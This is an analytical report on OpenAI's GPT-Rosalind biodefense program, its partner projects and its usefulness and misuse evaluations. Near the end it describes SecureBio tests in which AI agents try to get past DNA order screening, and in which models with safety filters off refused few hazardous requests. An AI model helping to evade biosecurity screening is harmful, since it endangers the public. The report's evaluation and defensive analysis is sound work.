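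The think tank IFP also gives a target for the whole industry in *How to secure the DNA supply chain*. It considers synthetic DNA the best point to interrupt a biological attack, because almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen depends on it. IFP estimates that roughly 80% of commercial providers must screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. Screening could work without full coverage if attackers can't tell which providers don't screen.

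In November, the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio restated its goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of DNA providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of them to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers, and attackers to stay uncertain about where an order might get past screening.

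Fourth Eon's project could improve accuracy and reduce delays for honest customers. It would do little for coverage, because better software doesn't help at companies that don't screen, unless lower review costs lead them to start. To keep attackers uncertain, Fourth Eon should also avoid publishing some details, such as which manufacturers use a weaker version.

### SecureDNA and the developers OpenAI did not name

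The Decoder also reported that SecureDNA, a nonprofit that offers DNA manufacturers free screening software, was using GPT-Rosalind, as did The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness*. The two reports probably count as one source, because both closely follow OpenAI's announcement. Stored copies of that announcement don't mention SecureDNA, and no page from SecureDNA confirming its involvement has been found. SecureDNA may well have taken part, but "using" could overstate its work as much as it did Fourth Eon's.

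SecureDNA would probably use GPT-Rosalind to help decide which sequences belong in its hazard database, rather than to analyze customers' orders. Its system encrypts those orders so that SecureDNA itself cannot read them, and sending them to OpenAI would undermine that privacy. SecureDNA could measure how many database entries specialists accepted or corrected, and whether the revised database caught more test sequences without raising more false alarms.

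There were probably other developers. OpenAI wrote that its "first set of organizations" covered work from prevention and early detection to medical countermeasures. Fourth Eon and SecureDNA both work on prevention. Unless OpenAI was also counting the three institutions, at least one developer working on detection or treatments has not been identified.

### Lawrence Livermore's search for countermeasures

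A virus can change enough to escape the drugs and antibodies that doctors use against it. Scientists may be able to repair an antibody by altering it, but there are far too many possible alterations to test. An antibody is a protein, a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Allowing any of the 20 at just ten positions gives about ten trillion possible versions, of which a laboratory might make and test a few hundred.

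Livermore narrows the search with AI, supercomputers and laboratory tests. In a typical project, design software generates promising variants of a molecule. Scientists run simulations to estimate how tightly each variant would bind to its target and whether it would hold together. They discard most of the candidates, then make the rest in the laboratory and measure what they do. The measurements guide the next round of designs, including when they contradict a simulation.

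Livermore was doing such work well before GPT-Rosalind. In 2024, its scientists and their partners published a redesigned COVID-19 antibody that worked against Omicron variants the original could no longer stop. They used other computational tools, so a new Livermore antibody would not by itself show that OpenAI's model had helped.

Shankar Sundaram, who directs the laboratory's Bioresilience Incubator, said in OpenAI's post that Livermore was studying whether AI tools could help scientists interpret data, identify stronger candidates, and connect design, simulation and experimental results more efficiently. For instance, a reasoning model might find that the antibodies that failed in the laboratory all share a change that scored highly in the simulations. It could then search the literature for an explanation and suggest what to try next.

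Neither Sundaram's statement nor OpenAI's description of Livermore's work mentions GPT-Rosalind by name. Livermore already had other OpenAI technology, so it may not have been using GPT-Rosalind, although the passage's placement under the announcement of wider access to the model suggests that it was. If Livermore later credits "OpenAI tools" with a discovery, it will need to specify which model it used.

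Sundaram also contributed to *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August policy report from Harvard (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). Part of the report is about strengthening biological resilience with AI and "functional data", meaning measurements of what biological sequences do. The subject is close to Livermore's project with OpenAI, but the report is not a test of the model.

Livermore could measure GPT-Rosalind's contribution by running some rounds of design with the model and others without it, while keeping the simulations and the laboratory budget the same. The main measure would be the share of tested candidates that blocked the virus. An increase from 20 of 200 without the model to 40 of 200 with it would be a substantial gain. Livermore could also report the time from one set of laboratory results to the next set of designs.

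Without such a comparison, it would be hard to separate the model's help from that of a faster supercomputer or a better simulation. OpenAI seems to have had this problem in mind in June, when it said it would favor projects "bounded enough to evaluate". Livermore's whole program is too large to evaluate this way, but redesigning a single antibody would be about the right size.

### The Applied Physics Laboratory's enzyme platform

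Of the three institutions, APL had the most specific plan. According to OpenAI, APL intends to build GPT-Rosalind into a protein engineering platform and use it to screen mutant enzymes faster. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and a mutant enzyme has one or more of its amino acids changed. Some changes make the enzyme work faster or last longer in the body, but many do nothing or ruin it.

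In this kind of screening, which is unrelated to checking DNA orders, scientists make many versions of an enzyme, measure how well each performs and keep the best, often as the starting point for another round. An enzyme 300 amino acids long has 5,700 versions with a single change and about 16 million with two. Robots can test many of these but not all, so much of the skill is in choosing which to make.

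OpenAI listed three uses: therapeutics, countermeasures and the characterization of emerging biological threats. An enzyme could itself be a countermeasure if it broke down a toxin in the bloodstream before the toxin did harm. Characterizing a threat might mean finding out whether a mutation in a virus's enzyme makes an existing drug less effective, which doctors would need to know early in an outbreak.

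This third use is also the most sensitive. Data on which changes help a harmful enzyme resist treatment could help a defender choose a better drug, but it could also help an attacker defeat the treatment. OpenAI did not say how it or APL would handle such results. APL does a lot of sensitive government work, so it can probably protect them well, but it may be unable to publish some of its most important findings.

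It isn't clear what GPT-Rosalind would do in the platform. It might choose which variants to make, write the instructions for each experiment or explain the results. A general reasoning model may not be the best tool for choosing variants, because smaller models trained only on protein sequences already rank them with little compute. GPT-Rosalind might be more useful for adding information those models lack, such as a finding in an old paper that a particular change makes the enzyme clump together.

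Still, APL's project should be the easiest of the four to evaluate. The laboratory could set a goal, such as making an enzyme work ten times faster, and count how many variants it must make to reach that goal with GPT-Rosalind, with a specialized protein model and with both. It could repeat the test on several enzymes, since one lucky choice could decide the result for a single enzyme. The enzymes could be benign, so APL could publish the comparison without revealing anything about a threat.

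APL should measure the total time to a laboratory result. If GPT-Rosalind ranked variants in an hour instead of a day, but the robots still needed three weeks to test them, the project would barely speed up. The model would save weeks only if its rankings were good enough to make some rounds of testing unnecessary.

### CEPI, the 100 Days Mission and Ebola

CEPI wants the world to be able to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. Britain first authorized a COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome, and even that was unusually fast.

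The 100-day target is feasible only if much of the work is done beforehand. The table lists the main stages and some places where a reasoning model might help. OpenAI announced none of these uses as a CEPI project.

| Stage | What has to happen | Possible use of a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Before an outbreak | Developers prepare prototype vaccines for important virus families; trial sites and factories stand ready | Find gaps in the research on a virus family |
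| Recognition | Laboratories identify and sequence the virus, then share the data | Compare the virus with its known relatives |
| Design | Developers adapt a prototype to the new virus | Suggest which part of the virus to target |
| Testing | Researchers check safety, dose and immune response, and gather evidence of protection | Draft trial protocols and analyze data |
| Manufacture and authorization | Factories scale up while trials continue; regulators review data as they arrive | Prepare documents and look for inconsistencies |

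Design, which AI companies tend to stress, took little of the time needed to develop a COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within two days of the genome's publication, so even a perfect design model could have saved only those two days. Most of the remaining time went on making doses, running trials and waiting to see whether vaccinated people fell ill.

Moderna moved so quickly because scientists had already spent years studying related coronaviruses. Finding a good target in a virus from a neglected family might take months, and a model that shortened this work could make a large difference. GPT-Rosalind might therefore be most useful before an outbreak, when CEPI and the developers it funds are building up the stock of prototypes.

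The Ebola outbreak under way at the launch was a hard test for the mission, because the licensed Ebola vaccines are for the Zaire species of the virus, not the Bundibugyo species that caused the outbreak. OpenAI announced CEPI's access 12 days after the emergency declaration on May 17. If the 100 days ran from that declaration, they ended on August 25.

Scientists first identified Bundibugyo in Uganda in 2007, however, and by 2013 researchers had protected monkeys from it with experimental vaccines. In 2026 there was still no product that had gone through human trials and had a manufacturer. Because outbreaks had been rare and fairly small, companies had few likely buyers and researchers had few chances to test whether a vaccine worked, problems that a reasoning model can do little to solve.

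It could have helped with practical work after an outbreak begins. CEPI staff might have used it to compare the evidence for several experimental vaccines, check a trial protocol for weaknesses or summarize safety data from related products. Finishing each task a few days sooner would matter in an epidemic, but someone would need a record of how long the work normally takes to know whether it was faster.

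The published claims about GPT-Rosalind and Ebola give little detail. OpenAI mentioned the outbreak only as one of the threats covered by CEPI's mission. Buntz wrote that CEPI was using the model to speed up vaccine development, including against Bundibugyo. Neither named a vaccine candidate or credited the model with designing, choosing or accelerating one. The September 10 version of OpenAI's post, from more than two weeks after day 100, still had the same sentence about the "current Ebola outbreak".

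Quick delivery of a Bundibugyo vaccine to patients would not by itself show that GPT-Rosalind had helped. If the candidate existed before May 29, earlier scientists designed it, although the model could still have helped with its trials. To show that the model contributed, CEPI or a vaccine developer would have to describe a specific task, what the model produced, how experts checked it and what they did differently as a result.

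CEPI also differs from the other partners because it mainly funds and coordinates vaccine work that others carry out. The companies and universities it pays would probably need separate approval to use the model, because OpenAI's usual rules forbid customers to share it with outsiders. A measurable result for CEPI itself might be faster funding decisions after an outbreak starts, provided that those decisions were at least as good as before.

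### Other money and another GPT-Rosalind result

OpenAI and the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation, have also supported biodefense work outside the program that is easy to confuse with it. The foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio Detection, which uses metagenomic sequencing to look for unfamiliar pathogens. According to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*, the money will help cut turnaround time from fourteen days to three, expand sample collection and further validate the system.

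The three-day target is clear, and a developer sponsored to work on early detection could adopt a similar one. But SecureBio's summary of the grant doesn't mention GPT-Rosalind. If SecureBio meets the target, the reason may be faster transport, more sequencing machines and more staff. The grant also shows how much early warning can cost beyond access to a model.

In October, the British government launched an AI Biosecurity Lab with funding from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, according to Tech.eu's *UK government launches AI Biosecurity Lab to tackle emerging biological threats* (2026). The lab is meant to support research on preventing, detecting and responding to biological threats. It may eventually produce useful defenses, but OpenAI's funding is not a result of Rosalind Biodefense.

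That same month, GPT-Rosalind did produce a result in brain research. Scientists had switched off 1,947 disease-linked genes in mice and measured the effects in about 7.7 million cells. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026), nearly 2,000 copies of the model, working as agents, processed the data in 32 minutes. OpenAI carried out the project with the company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research, neither of which is a named biodefense partner.

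This speed would be useful to a biodefense laboratory with a similar amount of data. Livermore, for example, could have agents look for patterns across thousands of failed antibody designs. But the agents in the mouse study produced possible explanations that scientists still had to test in the laboratory. The 32 minutes is the time the model took to generate leads, and doesn't measure how many were right.

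## What tests of the models show about usefulness and misuse

There are no results yet from the named partners, so most of the evidence about GPT-Rosalind comes from OpenAI's own tests. In the June system card, OpenAI reports how well GPT-Rosalind-5.5 performs on useful research tasks and on tasks that could matter to someone making a biological weapon. The card compares it throughout with GPT-5.5, the general model OpenAI started from, so the scores show fairly clearly what the extra training in biology added.

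### Four tests of research work

LifeSciBench is the broadest of the usefulness tests. Its tasks come from the work of practicing scientists, such as weighing evidence, designing an experiment or explaining a result to others. Outside experts judge the answers.

MedChemBench tests medicinal chemistry, the work of turning molecules into drugs. The model has to interpret chemical structures, predict how potent or toxic a compound will be, and choose between compounds when improving one property makes another worse. For some questions, it has to explain how to make a compound from simpler ingredients.

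GeneBench tests AI agents on long data analyses. An agent receives realistic data, plans an analysis, checks the data's quality, builds a statistical model and corrects for problems before giving an answer that a scientist could act on. Labwork Bench tests whether a model can work out how a change to a real laboratory procedure would affect the outcome, as scientists do when they fix or improve an experiment.

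The scores below are the share of tasks each model got right on its first attempt.

| Test | Who grades | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Length of GPT-Rosalind-5.5's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | Outside experts | 63.4% | 58.8% | 3% longer |
| MedChemBench | Not stated in the card | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7% shorter |
| GeneBench | Not stated in the card | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% shorter |
| Labwork Bench | Not stated in the card | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5% shorter |

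GPT-Rosalind-5.5 led on all four tests, but not by much. The card doesn't report the number of tasks or margins of error, so the 1.2-point gain on GeneBench could be chance. The 7.4-point gain on Labwork Bench looks more reliable. OpenAI built that test from proprietary data, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

The scores matter more to a prospective user than the gains. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 failed nearly four out of five GeneBench analyses. A scientist who trusted its answer to a long genomics problem would usually be misled, although one who checked each step might still save time.

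On its product page, OpenAI makes the GeneBench result sound much better by advertising a 53.7% increase in "performance per token" (a token is a short piece of text). Dividing each model's score by the average number of tokens it produced gives the same figure, so most of the increase comes from the model writing less. That matters to companies that pay by the token, but a sponsored biodefense team pays nothing and would probably prefer a model that is right more often.

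The comparison is also out of date. R&D World reported in June that GPT-Rosalind had the best overall LifeSciBench score in a group that included two general models, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI has released several stronger general models since then. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 28.7% of the problems in GeneBench-Pro, the successor to GeneBench, and 31.5% in its Pro mode. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-Rosalind-5.5's 21.6%, because the problems are different. Still, a team with access only to the 5.5 version would do well to try a current general model on the same work before assuming the specialized one is better.

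GeneBench-Pro has clearer grading. OpenAI generates the data for each problem, so it knows the correct answer in advance and a program can mark the response. This prevents graders from rewarding long, confident answers. But someone has to decide how the artificial data behave, and real data may behave differently.

OpenAI has also started to let outsiders look at its tests. It released ten GeneBench-Pro questions and planned to give 50 to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. On November 20, it posted *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* along with a paper on MedChemBench, more than five months after it first quoted scores from that test. Chemists can now use the paper to judge whether MedChemBench tests the right things.

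None of the four June tests measures biodefense work. GeneBench covers fields such as gene regulation and the large-scale study of proteins, but OpenAI doesn't list the analysis of pathogens in sewage among them. Drug chemistry is closer to biodefense, since some medical countermeasures are small-molecule drugs. Labwork Bench is probably the most relevant, because nearly any laboratory developing a vaccine or diagnostic has experiments that fail for unclear reasons.

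Even there, the test questions may use cleaner data than the real work does. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, posted on November 6, introduced BioBasicsBench, a test of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI explained that laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from published charts and images may miss. Outbreak data are messy too, because hospitals report cases late, samples degrade on the way to the laboratory, and two tests on one patient can give different results.

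OpenAI again used tests of medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research for GPT-Rosalind-6, but the model's October card has no chapter on Labwork Bench. The June model made its largest gain on that test, but its scores don't show how well the newer model would do. The omission makes it harder to track progress on the skill that laboratories might value most.

### Protein designs in the laboratory

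OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, describes a physical test of some of the proteins designed by GPT-6.2, a general model. The company Onava made these proteins and checked whether they attached to their targets. This is close to the work that Livermore and APL hope to speed up, but it was not a test of GPT-Rosalind and was not part of the biodefense program.

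In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed minibinders, which are very small proteins meant to bind to a chosen spot on a larger protein. The model reasoned about how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran ordinary computer code to explore possible shapes. Onava found evidence of binding for 35 of the 322 designs it tested, or 10.9%.

*OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of successes for each of the five targets, all human proteins. Eighteen were against the inflammatory protein IL-17A, and the other targets had eight, five, three and one. If Onava tested roughly equal numbers against each target, the success rates ranged from under 2% to about 28%. A laboratory starting on a new target could not know where in that range its success rate would fall.

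GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, but a specialized program, SolubleMPNN, chose the amino acids that would fold into them. Two more programs predicted which candidates would work, and Onava made only those that passed. The 10.9% is therefore a result of the whole process. A fairer test of the general model's contribution would replace it with a specialized tool for proposing shapes and keep the other programs the same.

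凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, makes a rough comparison between GPT-6 and RFdiffusion, a specialized design model that had a 19% success rate in the paper that introduced it. The two models were tested in separate studies, and a difference in targets or filtering could account for much of the gap. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that a general model has already replaced the specialized ones.

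The models did better when given a starting point. When OpenAI gave them a protein's known structure and asked for a new amino-acid sequence, their sequences bound 85% of the time in one case and 62% in another. OpenAI also had them rewrite the binding regions of existing antibodies and their smaller relatives, nanobodies. Of the redesigned molecules, 128 of 182 nanobodies and 179 of 272 antibody fragments bound their target.

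Those last results are the most interesting for biodefense because they come closest to Livermore's work on antibodies. But Onava tested whether redesigned antibodies still bound the same target, whereas Livermore needs antibodies that bind a target that has changed. Two-thirds of Onava's redesigns kept their binding, but redesigns may gain the ability to bind a changed target much less often.

The study's computer-based results were uneven. GPT-6.2 scored 93% on one test of predicting how a small molecule sits inside a protein, compared with 50% for a specialized program. OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38 on predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence, where 1 is a perfect match, and the specialized program ESMFold2 scored 0.93. OpenAI cautions that memorization may have raised some of the scores, because the structures were public.

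Binding is also only a first step towards a treatment, because a protein can stick to a virus without stopping it from entering a cell. Faisal points out that OpenAI published no measurements of how tightly the proteins bound, how well they worked or whether they were toxic. OpenAI calls the study a proof of concept and plans to test next whether the proteins do anything useful once attached.

OpenAI's other main laboratory result is a 40% cut in the cost of protein synthesis, from its work with Ginkgo Bioworks. OpenAI linked to that study at the start of the Rosalind Biodefense post as an example of AI advancing science, but the study predates the program and used an older, general-purpose model.

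The 40% saving per protein could still help a biodefense laboratory, which could make about two-thirds more proteins for the same money and so test more candidate antibodies or enzymes. The laboratory would gain much less if it spent most of its budget on staff, animal studies or secure facilities, as laboratories working on dangerous pathogens often do.

### Testing for dangerous skills

OpenAI's misuse tests look much like its usefulness tests. OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with four sets of questions about laboratory work and biological knowledge, and two tests of biological design. It also included scores for GPT-5.5 Pro, which can use roughly ten times as much computing power per answer.

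| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: errors in published protocols | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% |
| Biorisk knowledge | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Protein-binding prediction (best of four attempts) | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DNA sequence design | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% |

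ProtocolQA has 108 questions, each based on a common published procedure with a serious error added. The model reads a description of what went wrong and has to explain how to fix it. The three models scored within one question of each other.

TroubleshootingBench was harder to prepare. OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down procedures they had used themselves and to change several steps in any that came from a publication. They then invented three realistic mistakes for each of 52 procedures, and other experts reviewed the questions. The aim was to test tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by doing lab work and rarely write down.

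GPT-Rosalind-5.5 answered about 14 more of these 156 questions correctly than GPT-5.5, and it also beat the Pro version, which uses much more computing power. This was its clearest gain in the misuse tests. Its clearest gain in the usefulness tests was on Labwork Bench, which measures nearly the same skill. The training that made the model better at fixing failing vaccine experiments also made it better at fixing dangerous experiments that should not be done.

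OpenAI wrote the multiple-choice biorisk questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published them. They cover every stage of making a biological threat and concentrate on points where a person without hands-on experience would get stuck. OpenAI ran each model 32 times and marked its most common answer, which reduces the effect of occasional errors. All three models scored about 80%.

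GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did slightly worse on virology than the general model it came from. OpenAI explains that it didn't specifically train the model on virology or on making biological threats. That is reassuring for safety, but it also means a vaccine laboratory joining the biodefense program gets a model with no special training in viruses. The laboratory might benefit more from the model refusing fewer requests than from any added knowledge.

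OpenAI writes in the card that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or outscored GPT-5.5 on every misuse test except virology. In the card's tables, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also scored lower on ProtocolQA and DNA design, by less than a point on each. OpenAI presumably counted those as ties, which is reasonable.

In the DNA test, the model tries to redesign a random stretch of DNA so that a particular transcription factor will attach to it strongly. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and turn genes up or down. OpenAI compared the results with those of Ledidi, a free program for the same job, and decided that a model would have to beat it 80% of the time to show significant ability. With 550 starting sequences, GPT-Rosalind-5.5's score works out at about 75 wins, compared with 76 for GPT-5.5. Ledidi would therefore be a much better choice than either model for this task, whether the purpose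 was legitimate or harmful.

### One binder among five

Scores on the protein-binding test are easy to misread. OpenAI reasons that a dangerous AI system would probably need expert knowledge of how a biological sequence determines a protein's function, beyond what specialized design tools already provide. The test uses binding as a harmless stand-in for function.

In each problem the model receives five candidate proteins, all designed to bind to the same spot on a target, and has to work out which ones do. The five have very similar sequences, and AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, rates them all as likely to bind, but only one did in laboratory experiments. The model also gets the predicted structures, a computer and a web browser.

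GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 3.1%, even though OpenAI counted a problem as solved if the model succeeded in any of four attempts. Picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time, and OpenAI set its level of concern at 50%.

The model probably did so much worse than a coin toss or a roll of a die because OpenAI did not specify how many of the five candidates would bind. The model could name one, several or none, and the low scores suggest that only an exactly right answer counted. Since AlphaFold 2 had rated all five highly, the model may often have accepted two or more.

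That makes the gap between 3% and 50% look wider than it is. If the model had known that exactly one protein would bind, independent random guesses would have found it at least once in four attempts about 59% of the time, which is above OpenAI's level of concern. The test can work only if the model doesn't know how many proteins bind. It partly measures whether the model knows that most promising designs fail, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 apparently didn't act on this.

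OpenAI set a high threshold for concern because errors build up over the many steps of a biological project. A five-step project succeeds about 3% of the time if each step has a 50% chance of going right, and about 59% of the time if each has a 90% chance. On this view, a model that is unreliable at one essential step does not add much danger, however good it is at the others.

The argument is sensible, but it assumes that nobody checks the model's work along the way. A laboratory with five candidates can make all five and see which one binds. The model's judgment matters when a laboratory, like Livermore, has thousands of candidates but only enough money to test a few hundred.

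The result therefore also counts against the model's usefulness. Livermore would like help with almost exactly this task, choosing among designs that already look good on a computer, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could hardly do it. OpenAI placed the test in the chapter on danger, but a biodefense laboratory reading the card should probably give it more weight than MedChemBench.

In October, OpenAI dropped both design tests from the card for GPT-Rosalind-6 and added four others. By their titles, one is about whether an altered shell of AAV, a harmless virus used in gene therapy, can still package its contents. Another is about the function of SHP2, a human cell-signaling protein. The third is a screen for whether coronaviruses can enter cells through ACE2, the receptor that the COVID-19 virus uses. The fourth is about how viruses that infect bacteria evolve together with plasmids, the small rings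 of DNA that many bacteria carry.

The skill measured by the coronavirus test also has a defensive use. Scientists who collect viruses from bats want to know which ones could infect people, so that they can watch those more closely and prepare vaccines. A surveillance laboratory would therefore have reason to want a model with a high score, though the score would also be a reason for concern.

### Why "High" and not "Critical"

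OpenAI graded GPT-Rosalind-5.5 "High" in biology and chemistry, the same grade it gave GPT-5.5. The test results fit fairly well with the framework's distinction between helping a novice make a known threat and helping an expert make a new one, though the card gives no formula for turning test scores into grades.

The troubleshooting and knowledge tests relate to practical skills that novices lack. The model answered about half of the questions correctly on two of these tests and about four-fifths on another. GPT-5.5 had scored about the same and already had the same grade, so OpenAI could hardly have graded this model lower.

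Creating a new pathogen depends more on predicting what an unfamiliar sequence will do. The binding and DNA tests measure this ability, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored far below OpenAI's level of concern on both. Even allowing for the flaws in the binding test, nothing in the card suggests that the model could lead an expert to a new pathogen.

The High grade is still based on indirect evidence, because in these tests the model answers questions alone. A model can correctly answer a troubleshooting question that a novice would never think to ask. An experiment in which novices tried laboratory tasks with and without GPT-Rosalind would measure more directly how much it helps them, but OpenAI doesn't report one in the card.

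GPT-Rosalind-5.5 differs from OpenAI's other products in that it refuses requests less readily, not in its High grade for biology. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company also treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, including Luna, the cheapest.

OpenAI has begun to test its newer general models more directly for original work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several of these tests. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for this test, so the model cannot have read the answers. In another, the model invents methods for prediction problems in biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and originality.

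In a third test, by the firm Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to run a simulated laboratory project without human guidance. It had to modify three harmless organisms, handle samples and recover from mistakes over several simulated weeks. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for a worrying score. That makes a single result hard to grade, though scores can still show change from one model to the next.

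OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would come up with new threats. They used short, open-ended requests of the kind a non-specialist might make. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

This supports a grade below Critical for GPT-6.2 Astra, with some caution. There were only two experts, and OpenAI kept the details secret for good reasons, so outsiders can't check their judgment. The experts also deliberately asked questions as amateurs would. An expert who supplied half of an idea might get more from the model, and the Critical grade mainly concerns experts.

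### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

Outside testers have looked closely at OpenAI's general models. The most recent example is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on December 2, 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has funded SecureBio's detection work, but SecureBio writes that it kept control over its methods. No comparable outside report on GPT-Rosalind has turned up.

SecureBio's best-known test is a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, compared with a baseline of 21.6% for human experts. This means the model can answer narrow technical questions that would stump most specialists. It doesn't show that the model is a better virologist overall, because virologists can also handle samples, notice when something is wrong and ask a colleague.

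The 61% score excludes questions the model refused to answer. If a model refused 40 out of 100 questions and got 36 of the other 60 right, it would score 60%, but a user would have received only 36 correct answers. The public therefore gets less help than the score implies. SecureBio scores models this way to measure what they can do if someone gets around the refusals.

OpenAI's virology test also uses SecureBio questions, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 51.2% on it in June. The general model may well have overtaken the specialized one by November, but the scores are hard to compare. SecureBio removed refusals from its score, and the two organizations may have used different questions and settings.

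SecureBio found no sudden jump in ability between GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model scored about three points higher on virology and modestly higher on a test about human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialized knowledge. Ability had risen faster earlier in the year. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that on three of four knowledge tests, GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model the group had tested before.

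Other parts of the assessment tested GPT-6.2 Astra on complete tasks. In one, it had to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers describing them. A version without safeguards scored between 78% and 107%, sometimes beating the published baseline. Defenders could use this ability too. A small health agency, for example, might be able to recreate a useful research tool without hiring a specialist.

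Another test measured whether an AI agent could get past the screening of DNA orders. The version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. These scores give screening developers such as Fourth Eon and SecureDNA a reason to regularly test their products against current AI models.

An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its separate safety filters switched off refused only about 2% of the requests in this test. Versions with the filters on blocked every request throughout. OpenAI received SecureBio's preliminary findings on October 30 and had an updated version ready for testing a week later, before the public release on November 17. The updated version refused every request.

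This matters for GPT-Rosalind even though SecureBio tested a different model. SecureBio warns that people may find ways around the filters, or that a developer may switch them off for trusted users, which leaves the model's own refusals as the remaining barrier. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has no real-time blocking to stop harmful answers if its refusals weaken between versions, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did for a while.

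OpenAI's June card describes what GPT-Rosalind-5.5 should refuse but gives no score for how reliably it does so. SecureBio has a test that could help measure this, in which a model should refuse hazardous biology questions and answer harmless ones. Both results would be worth publishing for a biodefense model. People worried about misuse could see how often it refuses hazardous questions, and a vaccine team could estimate how often it would wrongly refuse legitimate ones.

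### From a test score to an earlier warning

A laboratory can use benchmarks to compare models cheaply and decide which one to try. A laboratory study is slower and covers fewer cases, but it can show that a design which looked excellent on a computer doesn't work. Outside testers can find mistakes that the developer missed, as SecureBio did. To learn whether the models protect people, someone would have to follow their output through a health agency to a decision.

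Suppose a city needs ten days to get from a sewage sample to a warning about a new virus. Collecting and preparing the sample takes four days, sequencing takes four and analysis takes two. A model that cut the analysis to half a day would make that step four times as fast, and a benchmark could accurately measure that speedup. But the warning would arrive after eight and a half days, only 15% sooner.

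If infections were doubling every five days, a warning issued a day and a half earlier would come when the outbreak was about 19% smaller. But if the city's health officials met only on Mondays to decide on warnings, the faster result might not lead to a warning any sooner, or it might lead to one a whole week sooner if it now arrived just before a meeting.

False alarms could cancel the benefit of faster analysis. If the analysis raised a false alarm every month, officials would soon wait for hospitals to confirm an outbreak before acting, and the warning would come later than it used to. None of OpenAI's published scores for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 measures how often it would raise a false alarm.

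Replaying a past epidemic would be an unreliable test because the model has probably read about it. Given early case reports from Wuhan, GPT-Rosalind might recognize COVID-19 from later accounts of the pandemic in its training data. The testers would need data that have never been public, or an invented outbreak with realistic noise, late reports and many weeks in which nothing is wrong.

Testers could run a preparedness exercise on data about an invented virus, with and without the model, and record when analysts raised the alarm, how often the alarm was false, and what officials decided to do. The exercise would take a few dozen analysts and perhaps a month, and the testers could invent a virus from which an attacker would learn nothing.

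## Whether restricted access gives defenders an advantage

OpenAI's case for Rosalind Biodefense is mainly about timing. The launch post and the June action plan each contain parts of it, which add up to an argument with four premises:

1. AI models that are good at biology will spread, whatever OpenAI does.
2. Defenders who get such a model early can build protection before attackers catch up.
3. Vetting keeps misuse by the early users low.
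4. The protection reaches the public in time.

The argument depends on all four assumptions. If the technology were not going to spread, the safest course might be to withhold it from everyone. If vetting didn't work, early access would help attackers too. A head start would be worth little if the resulting tools sat unused during the next outbreak.

The idea predates OpenAI's use of it. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, popularized "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wanted the "d" to also stand for decentralization and democracy because he distrusted plans that put a small group in charge of a powerful technology. OpenAI kept the emphasis on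 defense, but it alone decides which defenders get access through its program.

### How long the lead would last

OpenAI wrote in June that it expected biological capabilities to "continue diffusing across the ecosystem". By December, this was clear from SecureBio's chart of virology scores, where GPT-6.2 Astra shared the top with Claude Opus 5.5, a general model from Anthropic.

However, defenders lose their lead sooner when the technology spreads faster. GPT-Rosalind's users may have had little lead in knowledge, and mainly gained a model that refused fewer requests. Their advantage over an attacker therefore lasts only as long as the refusals and filters on other models keep working.

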